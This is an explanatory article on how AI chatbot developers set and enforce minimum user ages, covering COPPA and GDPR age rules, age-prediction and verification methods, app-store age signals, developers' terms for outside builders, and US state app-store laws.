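# How AI developers set and enforce minimum user ages

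## What a minimum age is and how it can be checked

A minimum age is the lowest age at which a developer's terms of service allow a person to use a product. For AI chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini that answer questions in ordinary language, the limit is usually 13 or 18. The terms are a contract between the company and the user, but they do not by themselves stop a ten-year-old from opening an account. Developers therefore also use age assurance, which means any method of finding out whether a user is above or below a given age. For years, developers simply asked users to enter their birthdate. In 2025 and 2026 they began to add checks that do not depend on the user's honesty.

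### How many minors use chatbots

In March 2026, the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in the United States for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a report from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media and technology for families. Of these children, 67% had used an AI chatbot. The share was 77% among those aged 16 and 17, 71% among those aged 13 to 15, and 58% among those aged 9 to 12.

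ChatGPT, the AI product that children in the survey named most often, has a minimum age of 13. The 58% figure for American preteens covers any use of any chatbot, even a single use, and ChatGPT also works without an account, so not all of these children have necessarily broken a company's terms. The share who hold an account that the terms forbid is presumably smaller.

Most of this use is for entertainment and homework, but a good deal of it is personal. In Common Sense Media's survey, 57% of children who used any kind of AI had asked it about their health or body, and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that a much lower share, 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17, had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot as of autumn 2025. The surveys differed in wording and age groups, and Pew's percentage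 is of all teenagers while Common Sense Media's is of AI users only. These differences probably explain more of the gap than any change over the winter. Common Sense Media also found that 17% of chatbot users said a chatbot had shown or told them something not meant for someone their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult.

Worldwide figures are rougher. About 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT in a given week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of March 2026. OpenAI staff told European online-safety organisations that April that total weekly users numbered around 900 million, according to the notes in Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026). Together, these figures imply that roughly one weekly user in nine is a minor. The 100 million must be an estimate,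 since it includes people who gave a false age or none.

The same difficulty affects what companies publish about teenagers' habits. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI's first report on teen use put the average below 15 minutes a day and the share who chat for more than three hours at a stretch below 2%. OpenAI can calculate these figures only for users it recognises as teenagers, and teenagers who pass as adults may behave quite differently.

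### Where 13 and 18 come from

The number 13 comes from American privacy law. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has enforced a rule under it since April 2000. eCFR's *§ 312.2 Definitions*, the government's online text of the rule as of June 2026, defines a child as "an individual under the age of 13". The rule binds companies whose services are directed to children under 13, and general-audience companies that have "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13. With limited exceptions, these companies must notify a parent and obtain the parent's verifiable consent before collecting the child's personal information. Personal information includes an email address, a photograph, a voice recording, and the number in a cookie that lets a company recognise a returning browser.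 A chatbot with accounts and stored conversations collects several of these from every user. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation.

In their guide to the COPPA rule, FTC staff explain that Congress chose 13 because it regarded younger children as particularly vulnerable to marketers and less able to understand the risks of giving out personal information online. Staff also tell parents that COPPA will not keep children away from pornography, because the law gives parents control over data and does not regulate content.

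The guide also largely explains why the birthdate box lasted so long. A company with a general audience does not have to ask users their ages. If it does ask, without nudging them towards an adult answer, it may rely on what they enter, even when the answer is false. Its duties begin when it learns that a particular user is under 13. So a company that bans under-13s in its terms and asks for a birthdate has done most of what COPPA requires, while one that checks more closely may learn that a user is under 13 and so take on duties. However, the FTC can still treat a service as directed to children, whatever its terms say, if its subject matter, design or actual audience suggests that it is.

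American law sets a single age, but in European law the age can vary by country from 13 to 16. Under Article 8 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, a child of 16 or over can consent to an online service's use of their personal data. Below 16, a parent must give or authorise the consent, but each member state may lower this age to as low as 13. Article 8 applies only where consent is the company's legal ground for using the data. The GDPR recognises other grounds, so the age limit does not govern every use of a child's data.

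Several European countries were considering changes to their age rules in May 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *What's Next for Age Assurance Laws in Europe* (2026), a law firm's survey from that month, put the age of digital consent at 13 in the United Kingdom, where the government was consulting on a change, and at 14 in Spain, where parliament was examining a draft law to raise it. The French government was pursuing a different type of bill, which would set a minimum age of 15 for access to certain social media. An access age determines whether a child may use a service at all. It is easily confused with an age of digital consent, which determines who may agree to the use of the child's data, because the numbers are so close.

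The other common minimum age, 18, is the age of majority in most US states and nearly all of Europe. Terms of service are a contract, and in many legal systems a minor can withdraw from a contract that would bind an adult. Article 8 of the GDPR leaves national contract law on minors unchanged, according to the text in Eduverse's *Children's consent*. A developer that admits only adults avoids the question of whether its terms bind minors, along with most questions about children's data. Eighteen is also the customary threshold for sexual content, which gives a company that wants to offer such content a second reason to use that limit.

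None of these numbers is based on evidence about when a chatbot is safe. Congress chose 13 for COPPA some 24 years before ChatGPT existed, with marketers in mind. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), based on more than 4,000 test prompts run in the summer and early autumn of 2026, rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18, including the 13- to 17-year-olds whom OpenAI's terms admit. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues that teenagers need access with protections built for them, and compares a ban until adulthood to keeping an earlier generation away from search engines. Evidence about how chatbots affect teenagers could in principle change either position.

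### Why developers stopped relying on the birthdate

The pressure came from deaths and from sexual content. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant and had validated whatever he told it. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI responded that the suit quoted his chats selectively and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Other families brought similar suits, and the FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children. OpenAI was also planning an "adult mode" with erotic text, which would be hard to launch without some idea of who was an adult.

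*OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Ahead of Adult Content* describes the new checks as both protecting minors and preparing for adult mode. These aims are compatible, but the second is relevant when reading OpenAI's account of its motives. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building towards age prediction* that it was working on a system to tell users over 18 from users under 18, and that it would put "teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom" where its principles conflict. Panzer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* that the system reached ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. In March, OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely.

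### Four kinds of age assurance

The simplest age check is self-declaration, in which the user types in a birthdate or ticks a box and nobody verifies it. It costs little to run and reveals very little about the user, but a child can get past it by entering a false birthdate or ticking the box.

In age prediction, a model guesses the user's age group from data the account already produces. The user does not need to do anything and may never learn that the model has made a guess. According to Common Sense Media, the inputs for ChatGPT include how long the account has existed, the hours it is active, usage patterns, conversation topics and the age the user stated.

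In facial age estimation, the user takes a selfie and a model estimates their age from the face. The method does not require identifying the person, whereas facial recognition matches a face to an identity.

Age verification means proving a user's age from an official record, usually an identity document that the checker matches to a selfie. It is the most certain method but requires the most personal information, since the checker sees the user's name and document as well as their date of birth. It also excludes people of any age who have no such document.

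A developer may also receive an app-store age signal, which is an age group that Apple's or Google's store passes to the maker of an app. The signal passes on a result rather than adding a fifth method of checking age, so it is only as reliable as the method the store used.

Companies tend to combine these methods in sequence. In the April 2026 briefing, OpenAI's staff described how ChatGPT does this. The user declares an age, and the prediction model looks for signs that the declaration is wrong. If the user's age remains uncertain, the account defaults to teen mode, a restricted version of the chatbot for users aged 13 to 17. The user can appeal by verifying their age. Each step requires more from the user than the one before, and most adults should never reach the last.

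### Missed minors and misflagged adults

Any of these methods can go wrong in two ways. A missed minor, someone under the limit whom the system treats as an adult (a false negative), gets a product that its developer considers unsuitable for them. A misflagged adult, whom the system treats as a minor (a false positive), loses features and may have to submit a selfie or a passport to get them back. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults complained of this when age prediction reached ChatGPT users around the world.

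Self-declaration and verification each produce a birthdate, which may be false. Prediction produces a likelihood and facial estimation an approximate age, so someone has to choose a threshold. Suppose a model scores every account from 0 to 100 on how likely its owner is to be under 18, and the developer puts every account at or above some threshold into teen mode. Suppose also that there are 100 accounts, 11 belonging to minors and 89 to adults, which is the proportion the reported ChatGPT figures imply. The other numbers below are hypothetical.

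| Threshold for teen mode | Minors in teen mode (of 11) | Missed minors | Misflagged adults (of 89) | Adults among all accounts in teen mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 of 7 |
| 50 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 20 of 30 |

All three rows use the same model with different thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 20 catches four of the five missed minors, but 19 adults lose their normal service. This trade-off exists because minors' and adults' scores overlap. A teacher who writes quizzes can look like a pupil, and no pattern of use reliably separates someone a month short of 18 from someone a month past it. Reducing both errors at once requires separating the two groups' scores further, with a better model or better evidence, such as a document.

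Adults in the table outnumber minors by about eight to one, so a one-percentage-point error rate among adults affects about eight times as many people as the same rate among minors. At ChatGPT's size, each account in the table represents nine million users, so the middle row would mean 18 million missed minors and 54 million misflagged adults every week.

For the same reason, one error rate is weak evidence of how well a system works. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI's model at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults, which would be 12 million people if 100 million minors used the service each week. Judging that result requires knowing how many adults the model misclassified as minors at the same setting, because a developer could avoid missing any minors by treating every user as a teenager.

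OpenAI's policy of defaulting to teen mode when in doubt sets a low threshold for treating a user as a minor. A reasonable argument for this is that an adult wrongly flagged as a minor has a reason to complain and a way to correct the mistake, while a minor who is missed has usually caused the mistake deliberately and will not report it. The argument is weaker for adults who have no identity document, or who do not want to attach one to an account that holds private conversations.

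A single cutoff at 18 also does not enforce the lower age limit. Under the rule in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, an account goes into teen mode if its owner states an age of 13 to 17 or if the model estimates an age under 18. As described, this rule would give teen mode to a ten-year-old who claims to be 30 but whom the model estimates to be under 18, even though the service's terms do not admit ten-year-olds.

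## The ages in developers' terms of service

OpenAI, Google and Meta let teenagers use their chatbots, in most countries from the age of 13. Anthropic, which makes Claude, allows only adults. The companies revise these rules often, so each row of the table below gives the date of its source. ChatGPT's limit comes from OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and, for users in Europe, its *Europe Terms of Use*. Claude's comes from Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), and Gemini's from Google's help pages. For Meta AI, the assistant inside Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, the table uses Meta's stated age as listed in *Meta AI*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The guide was written when the assistant ran on Llama 3, a model from 2024, so the age may have changed since.

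| Service | Minimum age | Part played by a parent or school | Regional differences | Date of document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13, or the age at which users in their country can consent | Under-18s need a parent's permission | In Europe, under-18s must also ask a parent to read the terms with them | 1 January 2026; European terms as of September 2026 |
| Claude | 18, or the local age of consent to the service if higher | None; a parent cannot admit a minor | None | 8 October 2025, still current in July 2026 |
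| Gemini, personal account | 13, or the country's higher age | None listed | Up to 16 in some countries | November 2026; list of countries, April 2026 |
| Gemini, child's account managed by a parent | No lower limit listed | A parent must switch Gemini on | Not offered in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK | July 2026 |
| Gemini, school account | 13, or the country's higher age | The school's administrator must switch Gemini on | As for personal accounts | November 2026 |
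| Gemini, work account | 18 | None | None listed | November 2026 |
| Meta AI | 13 | None listed | None listed | Undated |

### Differences between countries and accounts

Gemini's minimum age varies most. For personal accounts, it appears to follow the age at which Google lets people manage their own Google Account. That age is 13 by default, but Google lists 32 countries and territories where it is higher. It is 14 in ten of them, including Italy, Spain and South Korea, 15 in six, including France and Vietnam, and 16 in the other sixteen, including Germany and Ireland.

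In Europe, Google makes no exception for children below the national minimum age. They can only have a Google Account that a parent manages through Family Link, Google's parental-control service, and Google does not offer Gemini on those accounts in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the UK. A 15-year-old in Munich therefore cannot sign in to Gemini with a personal account even if both parents agree, while a 13-year-old in London can. The GDPR does not require this restriction, since it allows parents to consent on a child's behalf.

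OpenAI's terms are harder to apply to the same 15-year-old. They require users to be at least 13 "or the minimum age required in your country" to consent to the service. Anthropic's similar sentence ends with "whichever is higher", but OpenAI's does not. Read literally, OpenAI's sentence admits anyone who meets either condition, so a national minimum of 16 would have no effect. OpenAI presumably means the higher of the two. But it also requires every user under 18 to have a parent's permission, and under the GDPR that permission might be all that a 15-year-old in Munich needs.

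Of the four companies, only Google admits children under 13. According to its instructions for parents, Google gives such a child access only after a parent switches Gemini on in Family Link, and it emails the parent when the child first uses it. The rollout is gradual, so some children will still have no access after a parent switches it on. Google does not offer these children the setting that keeps a record of their Gemini activity. For all signed-in minors, it adds filters meant to stop Gemini from claiming to be a person, claiming human emotions or playing a harmful character. Google tells parents that the filters are "not perfect" and asks them to supervise the child and teach the child not to treat Gemini as a friend or discuss personal problems with it.

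Google's added filters for minors apply only to those who have signed in, and some features of the Gemini website do not require an account. A ten-year-old who never signs in gets only the filters that Google applies to everyone, and nobody asks for a parent's agreement. ChatGPT's ban on under-13s has a similar gap, since ChatGPT also works without an account.

The chatbot's risks don't easily explain why work accounts have a minimum age of 18, since a 17-year-old apprentice can use Gemini on a personal account but not on an employer's account. Google may have built its protections for minors only into the other kinds of account, or it may not want to deal with minors under a business contract.

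Families may break some of these rules without noticing. Both OpenAI and Anthropic forbid users to make their accounts available to anyone else. A parent who lets a nine-year-old use their ChatGPT account therefore breaches OpenAI's terms, arguably even if the parent sits beside the child. Yet Google recommends that young children use chatbots together with a parent.

### Products that other companies build

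The limits in the table cover only each company's own chatbot. Other businesses build products on the same models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. These businesses agree to separate terms, which have their own age rules. A child too young to use a chatbot under its terms might therefore still use the same model in a homework app or a game.

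Google is the strictest with these outside developers. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March, require them to be at least 18 and bar them from using the API in a product aimed at under-18s or "likely to be accessed" by them. Two-thirds of American children aged 9 to 17 have used an AI chatbot, so the "likely to be accessed" condition could cover almost any free, general-purpose chatbot. Google probably does not enforce it that broadly, but an outside developer who wants to be certain of complying has to avoid young users altogether. The terms do not govern direct use of Google Cloud Platform, Google's cloud computing service, which has its own terms.

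As a result, an eight-year-old in the United States may use Gemini in Google's own app with a parent's agreement, but a small company may not use the Gemini API to build that child a reading tutor.

Anthropic does the reverse. In Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers*, the company restricts its own consumer services to adults and refers outside developers whose products let minors talk to its models to a further set of guidelines. In these guidelines, as of August 2026, Anthropic asks such organisations for four things:

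- Safety features suited to the product. Anthropic's examples are age verification, content filtering, a way to monitor and report problems, and material that teaches minors to use the product safely.
- Use of Anthropic's child-safety system prompt, where it provides one. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. Anthropic warns that its own measures are not infallible and should come on top of the organisation's.
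- Compliance with child-safety and privacy laws such as COPPA, and a public statement of that compliance.
- A clear notice to users that they are talking to an AI system and not a human.

As of late November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes these guidelines binding on every product that serves minors, and defines a minor as anyone under 18 regardless of local law. Under the guidelines, organisations "should" add safety features, which "may include" the ones Anthropic lists, so an outside developer could presumably comply without verifying anyone's age if it had other measures in place. The notice about AI adds little, because the *Usage Policy* already requires one from every consumer chatbot built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic sets no minimum age for children using these products. It also has no parental-consent rule of its own, so consent is needed only where the law requires it,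 as COPPA does for under-13s in the United States.

Anthropic periodically audits organisations. If an organisation has a high rate of violations and has not added the safeguards, Anthropic may ask it to add them, and may suspend or close its account if it refuses or the violations continue. This seems a weak check on a careless company, which could run a product for children without the safeguards until enough violations had occurred for Anthropic to notice.

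The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers forbids them to let minors, including 16- and 17-year-olds, use its services without the consent of a parent or guardian. On paper, this rule is stricter for teenagers than Anthropic's. A 14-year-old American could use a study app built on Claude with no parent involved, but would need a parent's consent if the same app were built on OpenAI's models.

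OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, apply to both ordinary users and outside developers. They prohibit exposing minors to graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content, shaming their bodies, and underage sexual or violent roleplay. They also prohibit promoting unhealthy dieting or exercise, dangerous challenges, or age-restricted goods to minors. An outside developer can comply by finding out which users are minors or by keeping the material from everyone. The second way is cheaper for a general-audience app and needs no age check.

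To help with this, OpenAI published safety policies in March 2026, written as prompts that outside developers can adapt. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) lists their topics, which are close to the prohibitions above. OpenAI called the policies a starting point, not a guarantee of teen safety, and said they did not reflect all of the company's internal safeguards. Teenagers may therefore get less protection in an outside product than in ChatGPT, unless the outside developer adds more.

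Outside developers bear most of the responsibility for what happens in their applications. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* makes them responsible for ensuring that their users comply with the law. Under the May 2025 agreement, a customer must also cover OpenAI's losses when a third party brings a claim over the customer's application, and the agreement's general cap on damages does not apply to that duty. If parents sued over a homework app, OpenAI could try to recover its costs from the app's maker. A large publisher could perhaps pay, but a start-up with four employees probably could not, so the clause may do less to encourage caution among the smallest companies.

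Anthropic says it leaves so much to outside developers because they control the product's design, audience and content, and so are best placed to deal with its risks. This is plausible for a reading tutor for eight-year-olds, whose developer knows roughly who the users are and can limit the model to reading. It is less plausible for a general companion app, whose developer knows little more about the users than Anthropic would and probably has fewer people working on safety.

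### Whether to exclude or admit teenagers

Anthropic's two sets of rules are compatible, because a company can consider a model suitable for children inside a well-supervised product and still limit its own general-purpose chatbot to adults. Whether that chatbot should admit teenagers is a harder question.

The practical reason to exclude minors is that an adult product needs no teen version. A developer that admits 13-year-olds has to decide what they may read, adjust the model accordingly, test the result, and repeat this for every new model. Anthropic also has less reason than some competitors to separate adults from minors, because it forbids sexually explicit content for everyone. The adult mode that OpenAI postponed, by contrast, would need an age check to keep minors away from erotica.

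A teen version also seems hard to build well. In September 2025 Common Sense Media's *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated both of Gemini's versions for minors "High Risk". It concluded that each appeared to be the adult product with some safety features added, and that both could share unsuitable material about sex, drugs and mental health. Both versions also failed to recognise serious mental health symptoms, and they treated all children or all teenagers alike despite large differences in development. They did tell children clearly that they were a computer and not a friend. The assessment is more than a year old and Google has since replaced its models, but Common Sense Media's 2026 verdict on ChatGPT's teen mode was harsher, so the problem may remain. A developer that doubts it could do better has a reasonable case for not offering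 a teen version.

The second reason to exclude minors is that it reduces legal exposure, though it is difficult to say by how much. The benefit shrinks if minors use the product anyway, since COPPA's duties, for instance, depend on what a company knows about its users and not only on its terms. If a 15-year-old came to harm on an adults-only chatbot, the developer could argue that the teenager had broken the rule, and the family could reply that the developer had made it easy to break. The lawsuits over ChatGPT will not resolve that dispute, because OpenAI's terms allow teenagers.

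How well an age limit excludes minors depends largely on the checks behind it. Anthropic asks new users to confirm their age. According to SQ Magazine, its privacy policy, updated in June 2026, also lets it demand proof of age from existing users who seem to be under 18. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that in some US states, Claude's mobile app blocks people whose app-store account shows that they are under 18. Elsewhere, a 16-year-old who claims to be an adult can use Claude until something reveals their age.

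Experience with social media suggests that many children under the minimum age will try to sign up. In 2024 roughly 80% of Australians aged 8 to 12, perhaps 1.3 million children, used social media, according to eSafety Commissioner figures in eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data*. Most of the eight big platforms that the regulator reviewed relied on users to give their real birthdate at sign-up. These figures do not carry over directly to chatbots, because children join social media to be with their friends and fewer of them probably feel as drawn to Claude. Still, a limit that relies on users' honesty clearly does not keep out children who badly want to join.

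This is where the case for admitting teenagers begins. If they will use chatbots whatever the terms provide, it may be better to give them a version with protections and a reason to be honest about their age. The incentives do differ a lot between the two approaches. An account that ChatGPT moves into teen mode stays open, as OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* sets out. On Claude, an honest 16-year-old gets no account. Teen mode even has an advantage over the adult version, since OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* promises that teenagers currently see no advertisements, while adults on the free plan or the Go subscription may. (This also gives OpenAI a small financial reason not to look too hard, because a missed minor on the free plan may see advertisements and a recognised one does not.)

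To illustrate the disagreement, suppose that 100 teenagers want to use a chatbot, and that 40 of them give up and 60 claim to be adults if the minimum age is 18. If the minimum age is 13 and there is a teen mode, only 30 claim to be adults, because they lose less by telling the truth. In both cases, the developer's checks catch half of those who lie.

| Rule | Get the adult version | Get teen mode | Turned away |
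|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age 18 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Minimum age 13, with teen mode | 15 | 85 | 0 |

Admitting teenagers halves the number who use the adult version, but it also puts 85 into teen mode, which none would otherwise have used. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful teen mode is and what the 70 would have done instead.

One teenager's use of the adult version counts here as one unit of harm, and one teenager's use of teen mode as *t* units. If the 70 teenagers turned away do something harmless instead, exclusion causes 30 units of harm and admission causes 15 + 85*t*. Admission is then less harmful only if *t* is below 15/85, or about 0.18, which means that teen mode has to remove more than 82% of the adult version's harm. If all 70 use the adult version of another company's chatbot, exclusion causes 100 units, and admission is less harmful as long as teen mode is any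 improvement at all.

As age checks improve, developers that admit teenagers need a better teen mode to justify the choice on safety grounds alone. If the only check is the user's word and teenagers who are turned away do something harmless instead, teen mode would have to remove only about 57% of the harm for admitting teenagers to be as safe as excluding them. With perfect checks, it would have to remove all of the harm, because exclusion would keep every teenager away from the product.

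The calculation leaves out benefits and treats different kinds of harm as a single quantity. The shares are also hard to measure, because a teenager who successfully lies about their age looks like an adult in the developer's records. Still, the calculation shows that two people who agree about how good ChatGPT's teen mode is could disagree about whether to admit teenagers, if one expects excluded teenagers to do their homework unaided and the other expects them to find a worse chatbot.

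For any single company, the second expectation looks more realistic. A 16-year-old whom Anthropic turns away can open ChatGPT, Gemini or Meta AI the same afternoon, within the rules of all three in most countries. Anthropic's rule therefore deprives teenagers of little, and may protect them less than it appears to. If every large developer adopted a limit of 18, teenagers' remaining options would be worse, including lying about their age and using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an account. So a good reason for one company to exclude minors doesn't automatically justify all of them doing so.

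Learning is the main benefit that the calculation omits, and the two sides disagree about it less than they seem to. Common Sense Media, a severe critic of the teen versions, considered independent chatbot use safe for ages 13 to 17 as of September 2025, but only for schoolwork, homework and creative projects. It advised supervision for ages 6 to 12, no chatbots for children of 5 and under, and no use for companionship or emotional support by anyone under 18. These limits depend on activity as well as age. Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, made a similar distinction when it stopped offering open-ended chat to minors. Limiting use by activity also weakens the claim that teenagers need access to general chatbots to learn from AI, because a school can give them a homework tool built on Claude that may refuse to talk about anything else.

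Such a line would be harder to keep with a general chatbot, because the same teenager may ask it for help with an essay and then with a quarrel with a friend. Over a third of the American children who use AI have discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Developers that admit teenagers for homework have to plan for these conversations too, and so do developers that exclude teenagers, because some get in anyway.

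## Stated birthdates and age signals from app stores

ChatGPT asks new users for their date of birth. Claude, which admits only adults, asks new users to confirm that they are 18 or over, according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, a help page dated May 2026. Gemini appears to rely on the age in the user's Google Account, and Meta AI presumably relies on the age that Facebook, Instagram or another host app already has. A child who previously gave Google a false birthdate may therefore be able to use Gemini without entering one again.

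ChatGPT puts a 15-year-old who gives their real age into teen mode, while COPPA requires OpenAI to turn an honest 12-year-old away or involve a parent. On Claude, neither a 12-year-old nor a 17-year-old can answer truthfully and get an account. Claude's question also makes the required answer obvious. Anthropic learns nothing about a child who gives up, and has only a claim of adulthood from one who clicks through. A birthdate box that mentions no limit is slightly harder to get past, though a rejected child can presumably try again with an earlier year.

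### False birthdates

The best indication of how many children get past such questions is still the eSafety Commissioner's estimate that about 80% of Australians aged 8 to 12 used social media in 2024. The share who typed a false date themselves must be lower, since some will have used a parent's account and some parents will have filled in the form. Enforcement counts are a worse guide. According to *Declared Age Range*, an explainer from the advertising trade publication PPC Land, Meta removed 756,000 accounts of under-16s in Australia in seven months. But the country had only recently raised the minimum age to 16, so many of those teenagers may have given their true age under the old rules.

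A false birthdate also keeps an account's stated age wrong as the child grows up. If an 11-year-old claims to be 13 to get into ChatGPT, the account's stated age reaches 18 when the child is 16, and the account may leave teen mode two years early. The account settings show only an age category and do not let the user edit the date of birth. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, a teenager who receives notice that the protections are about to end can start age verification to keep them. This will help users who entered the wrong birthdate by accident, but it is unlikely to help much with those who lied, because they would have to volunteer for an identity check in order to lose features. OpenAI's age prediction, which can override a stated age, is the more realistic safeguard.

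### Visitors who do not log in

Someone who uses ChatGPT without an account has not stated an age. OpenAI's default to teen mode when in doubt should cover them, because *Our approach to age prediction* extends that default to cases where the company has "incomplete information", and here it has neither a birthdate nor an account history. By contrast, Gemini's extra filters for minors apply only to people who have signed in.

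These defaults have odd results. A 12-year-old who uses ChatGPT without logging in gets more protection than one who logs in with an adult's birthdate. On Gemini, a 14-year-old can avoid the filters for minors by signing out, but loses the features that need an account. Adults who don't log in to ChatGPT lose some freedom, but can regain it by opening an account. OpenAI's approach seems better for safety, and California now has a similar law. SB 1119, a chatbot statute signed in September 2026, requires operators to determine every user's age or protect everyone as a minor, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*.

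### How an app-store signal reaches a developer

Apple and Google already have an age on record for many phone users, and both now let apps request it. Apple released its tool worldwide in September 2025 with iOS 26, the iPhone's operating system. Google's version started in Brazil in March 2026. In July, Feng (2026) announced in *Delivering safer, age-appropriate experiences on Google Play* that it would reach Australia and Canada by mid-August and all users later in the year.

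The account holder usually enters the age, though a parent may enter it for a child in a family group. The store may or may not then confirm it. Apple's developer documentation, *Declared Age Range*, states that the information comes from the user or a parent and "may be confirmed" with a payment method, a government ID or something else. Outside places with special laws, a signal can therefore be an unconfirmed birthdate that the user entered elsewhere.

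Next, adults decide whether to share their age, and parents decide for their children. On an iPhone, the parent of a child in a family group can choose to share the child's age with an app always, never, or only after asking the child each time. On Android, parents make one choice in Family Link for all apps that use the signal, and sharing is off by default. A developer that gets no answer cannot tell whether a child's parent or a privacy-minded adult refused.

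If the answer is yes, the app receives an age group, not a birthdate. Google's default groups are 0 to 12, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. Developers can replace these by naming up to three minimum ages, at least two years apart. Apple has a similar arrangement. An app for adults needs only one boundary, at 18, while ChatGPT would need two, at 13 and 18. A developer that wanted to follow Europe's ages of digital consent exactly would have trouble on Android, because those ages (13, 14, 15 and 16) are only a year apart.

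Each signal also carries a label for how the store knows the age. Google's *Understand age signals responses* lists four tiers:

- Tier A means that the user gave their age to Google, which may or may not have confirmed it.
- Tier B means that a parent or guardian manages the age.
- Tier C means that Google assessed it from a credit card, email address, selfie, government ID or tax ID.
- Tier D means that Google checked a government ID together with a selfie, or a digital ID.

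The top two tiers appear only where the law makes verification mandatory, as in Texas. Elsewhere, Google reports an adult as Tier A whether they showed a passport or only typed a birthdate. Apple also reports methods such as payment-card and ID checks only in certain regions. So in most of the world, developers cannot give more weight to stronger evidence of age, even when the store has it.

Finally, the developer decides how to respond to the age signal. Apple makes developers solely responsible for complying with the law, and Google makes them responsible for providing suitable experiences. An app may use the signal to hide a feature, switch on a teen mode, refuse entry or do nothing. Apple also blocks some downloads itself. Since 24 February 2026, it has blocked users in Australia, Brazil and Singapore from downloading apps rated 18+ until it confirms that they are adults, according to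 MacRumors' *Apple Now Blocks 18+ App Downloads in Australia, Brazil, and Singapore* (2026). This block works only if the app's rating is right. PPC Land cites research that found 60% of 4,346 AI companion apps had ratings that made them accessible to minors.

### What Claude does with the signal

Claude's mobile app does not let people create an account or sign in if Apple's or Google's app store has identified them as under 18. Anthropic is introducing this restriction in stages in US states whose laws require app stores to verify users' ages and pass them on to apps.

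A user who disputes the result has to take it up with Apple or Google, because Anthropic cannot see or change the store's records. Anthropic says that in a family group, a parent may have set the age when the account was created, so the user may need the parent's help to correct it. If Anthropic's own systems flag a user as a possible minor, the user can instead appeal through Yoti, an outside company that checks ages, and gets the account back after passing the check.

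Even a correct record can block an adult for a while. To avoid revealing birthdays, Apple keeps reporting a person's old age group until the anniversary of the day they declared their age, according to PPC Land. Someone who declares their age on 1 March and turns 18 on 10 March could count as a minor for almost another year unless they change the setting by hand. Google updates the group within two to eight weeks of a birthday.

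Claude is an easy case because it is only for adults, so Anthropic only needs to know whether a user is old enough. A developer that admits teenagers also has to decide which age to use when the app store's signal and the user's stated birthdate disagree. Using the lower age is the cautious choice, but it lets a parent's mistaken entry override an adult user's stated birthdate.

### The laws behind the signal

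*App Store Accountability Act Comparison Chart* (Hales, 2026) compares the laws that Texas, Utah and Louisiana passed in 2025. All three require stores to verify each new user's age group, connect minors' accounts to a parent's, and get the parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Developers must then receive and use the age group. Alabama passed a similar law in 2026. California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) instead requires the operating system to pass on an age group but does not require anyone to verify it. The table shows the laws as of September 2026.

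| State | Who sends the signal | How the age is established | Date for the main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (SB 2420) | App store | "Commercially reasonable" verification | In force since 28 May 2026, with an appeal pending | State attorney general |
| Alabama | App store | Verification, under rules from the attorney general | 1 January 2027 | Not covered here |
| California (AB 1043) | Operating system and app store | Statement by the user or parent | 1 January 2027 | Not covered here |
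| Utah (SB 142) | App store | Verification; a parent may vouch for a minor | 6 May 2027 | Private lawsuits only |
| Louisiana (HB 570) | App store | Verification; a parent may vouch for a minor | 1 July 2027 | State attorney general |

Only the Texas law has been through substantial litigation. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but in December 2025 Robert Pitman, a federal judge in Austin, blocked it as a probable violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He compared it to making every bookstore check each customer's age at the door. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, let the law take effect on 28 May 2026. A week later it ruled that the law could stay in force during the appeal, which it expected Texas to win, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says* (2026). On 6 July the Supreme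 Court declined without comment to intervene, as Cobler and Nguyen (2026) reported in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*.

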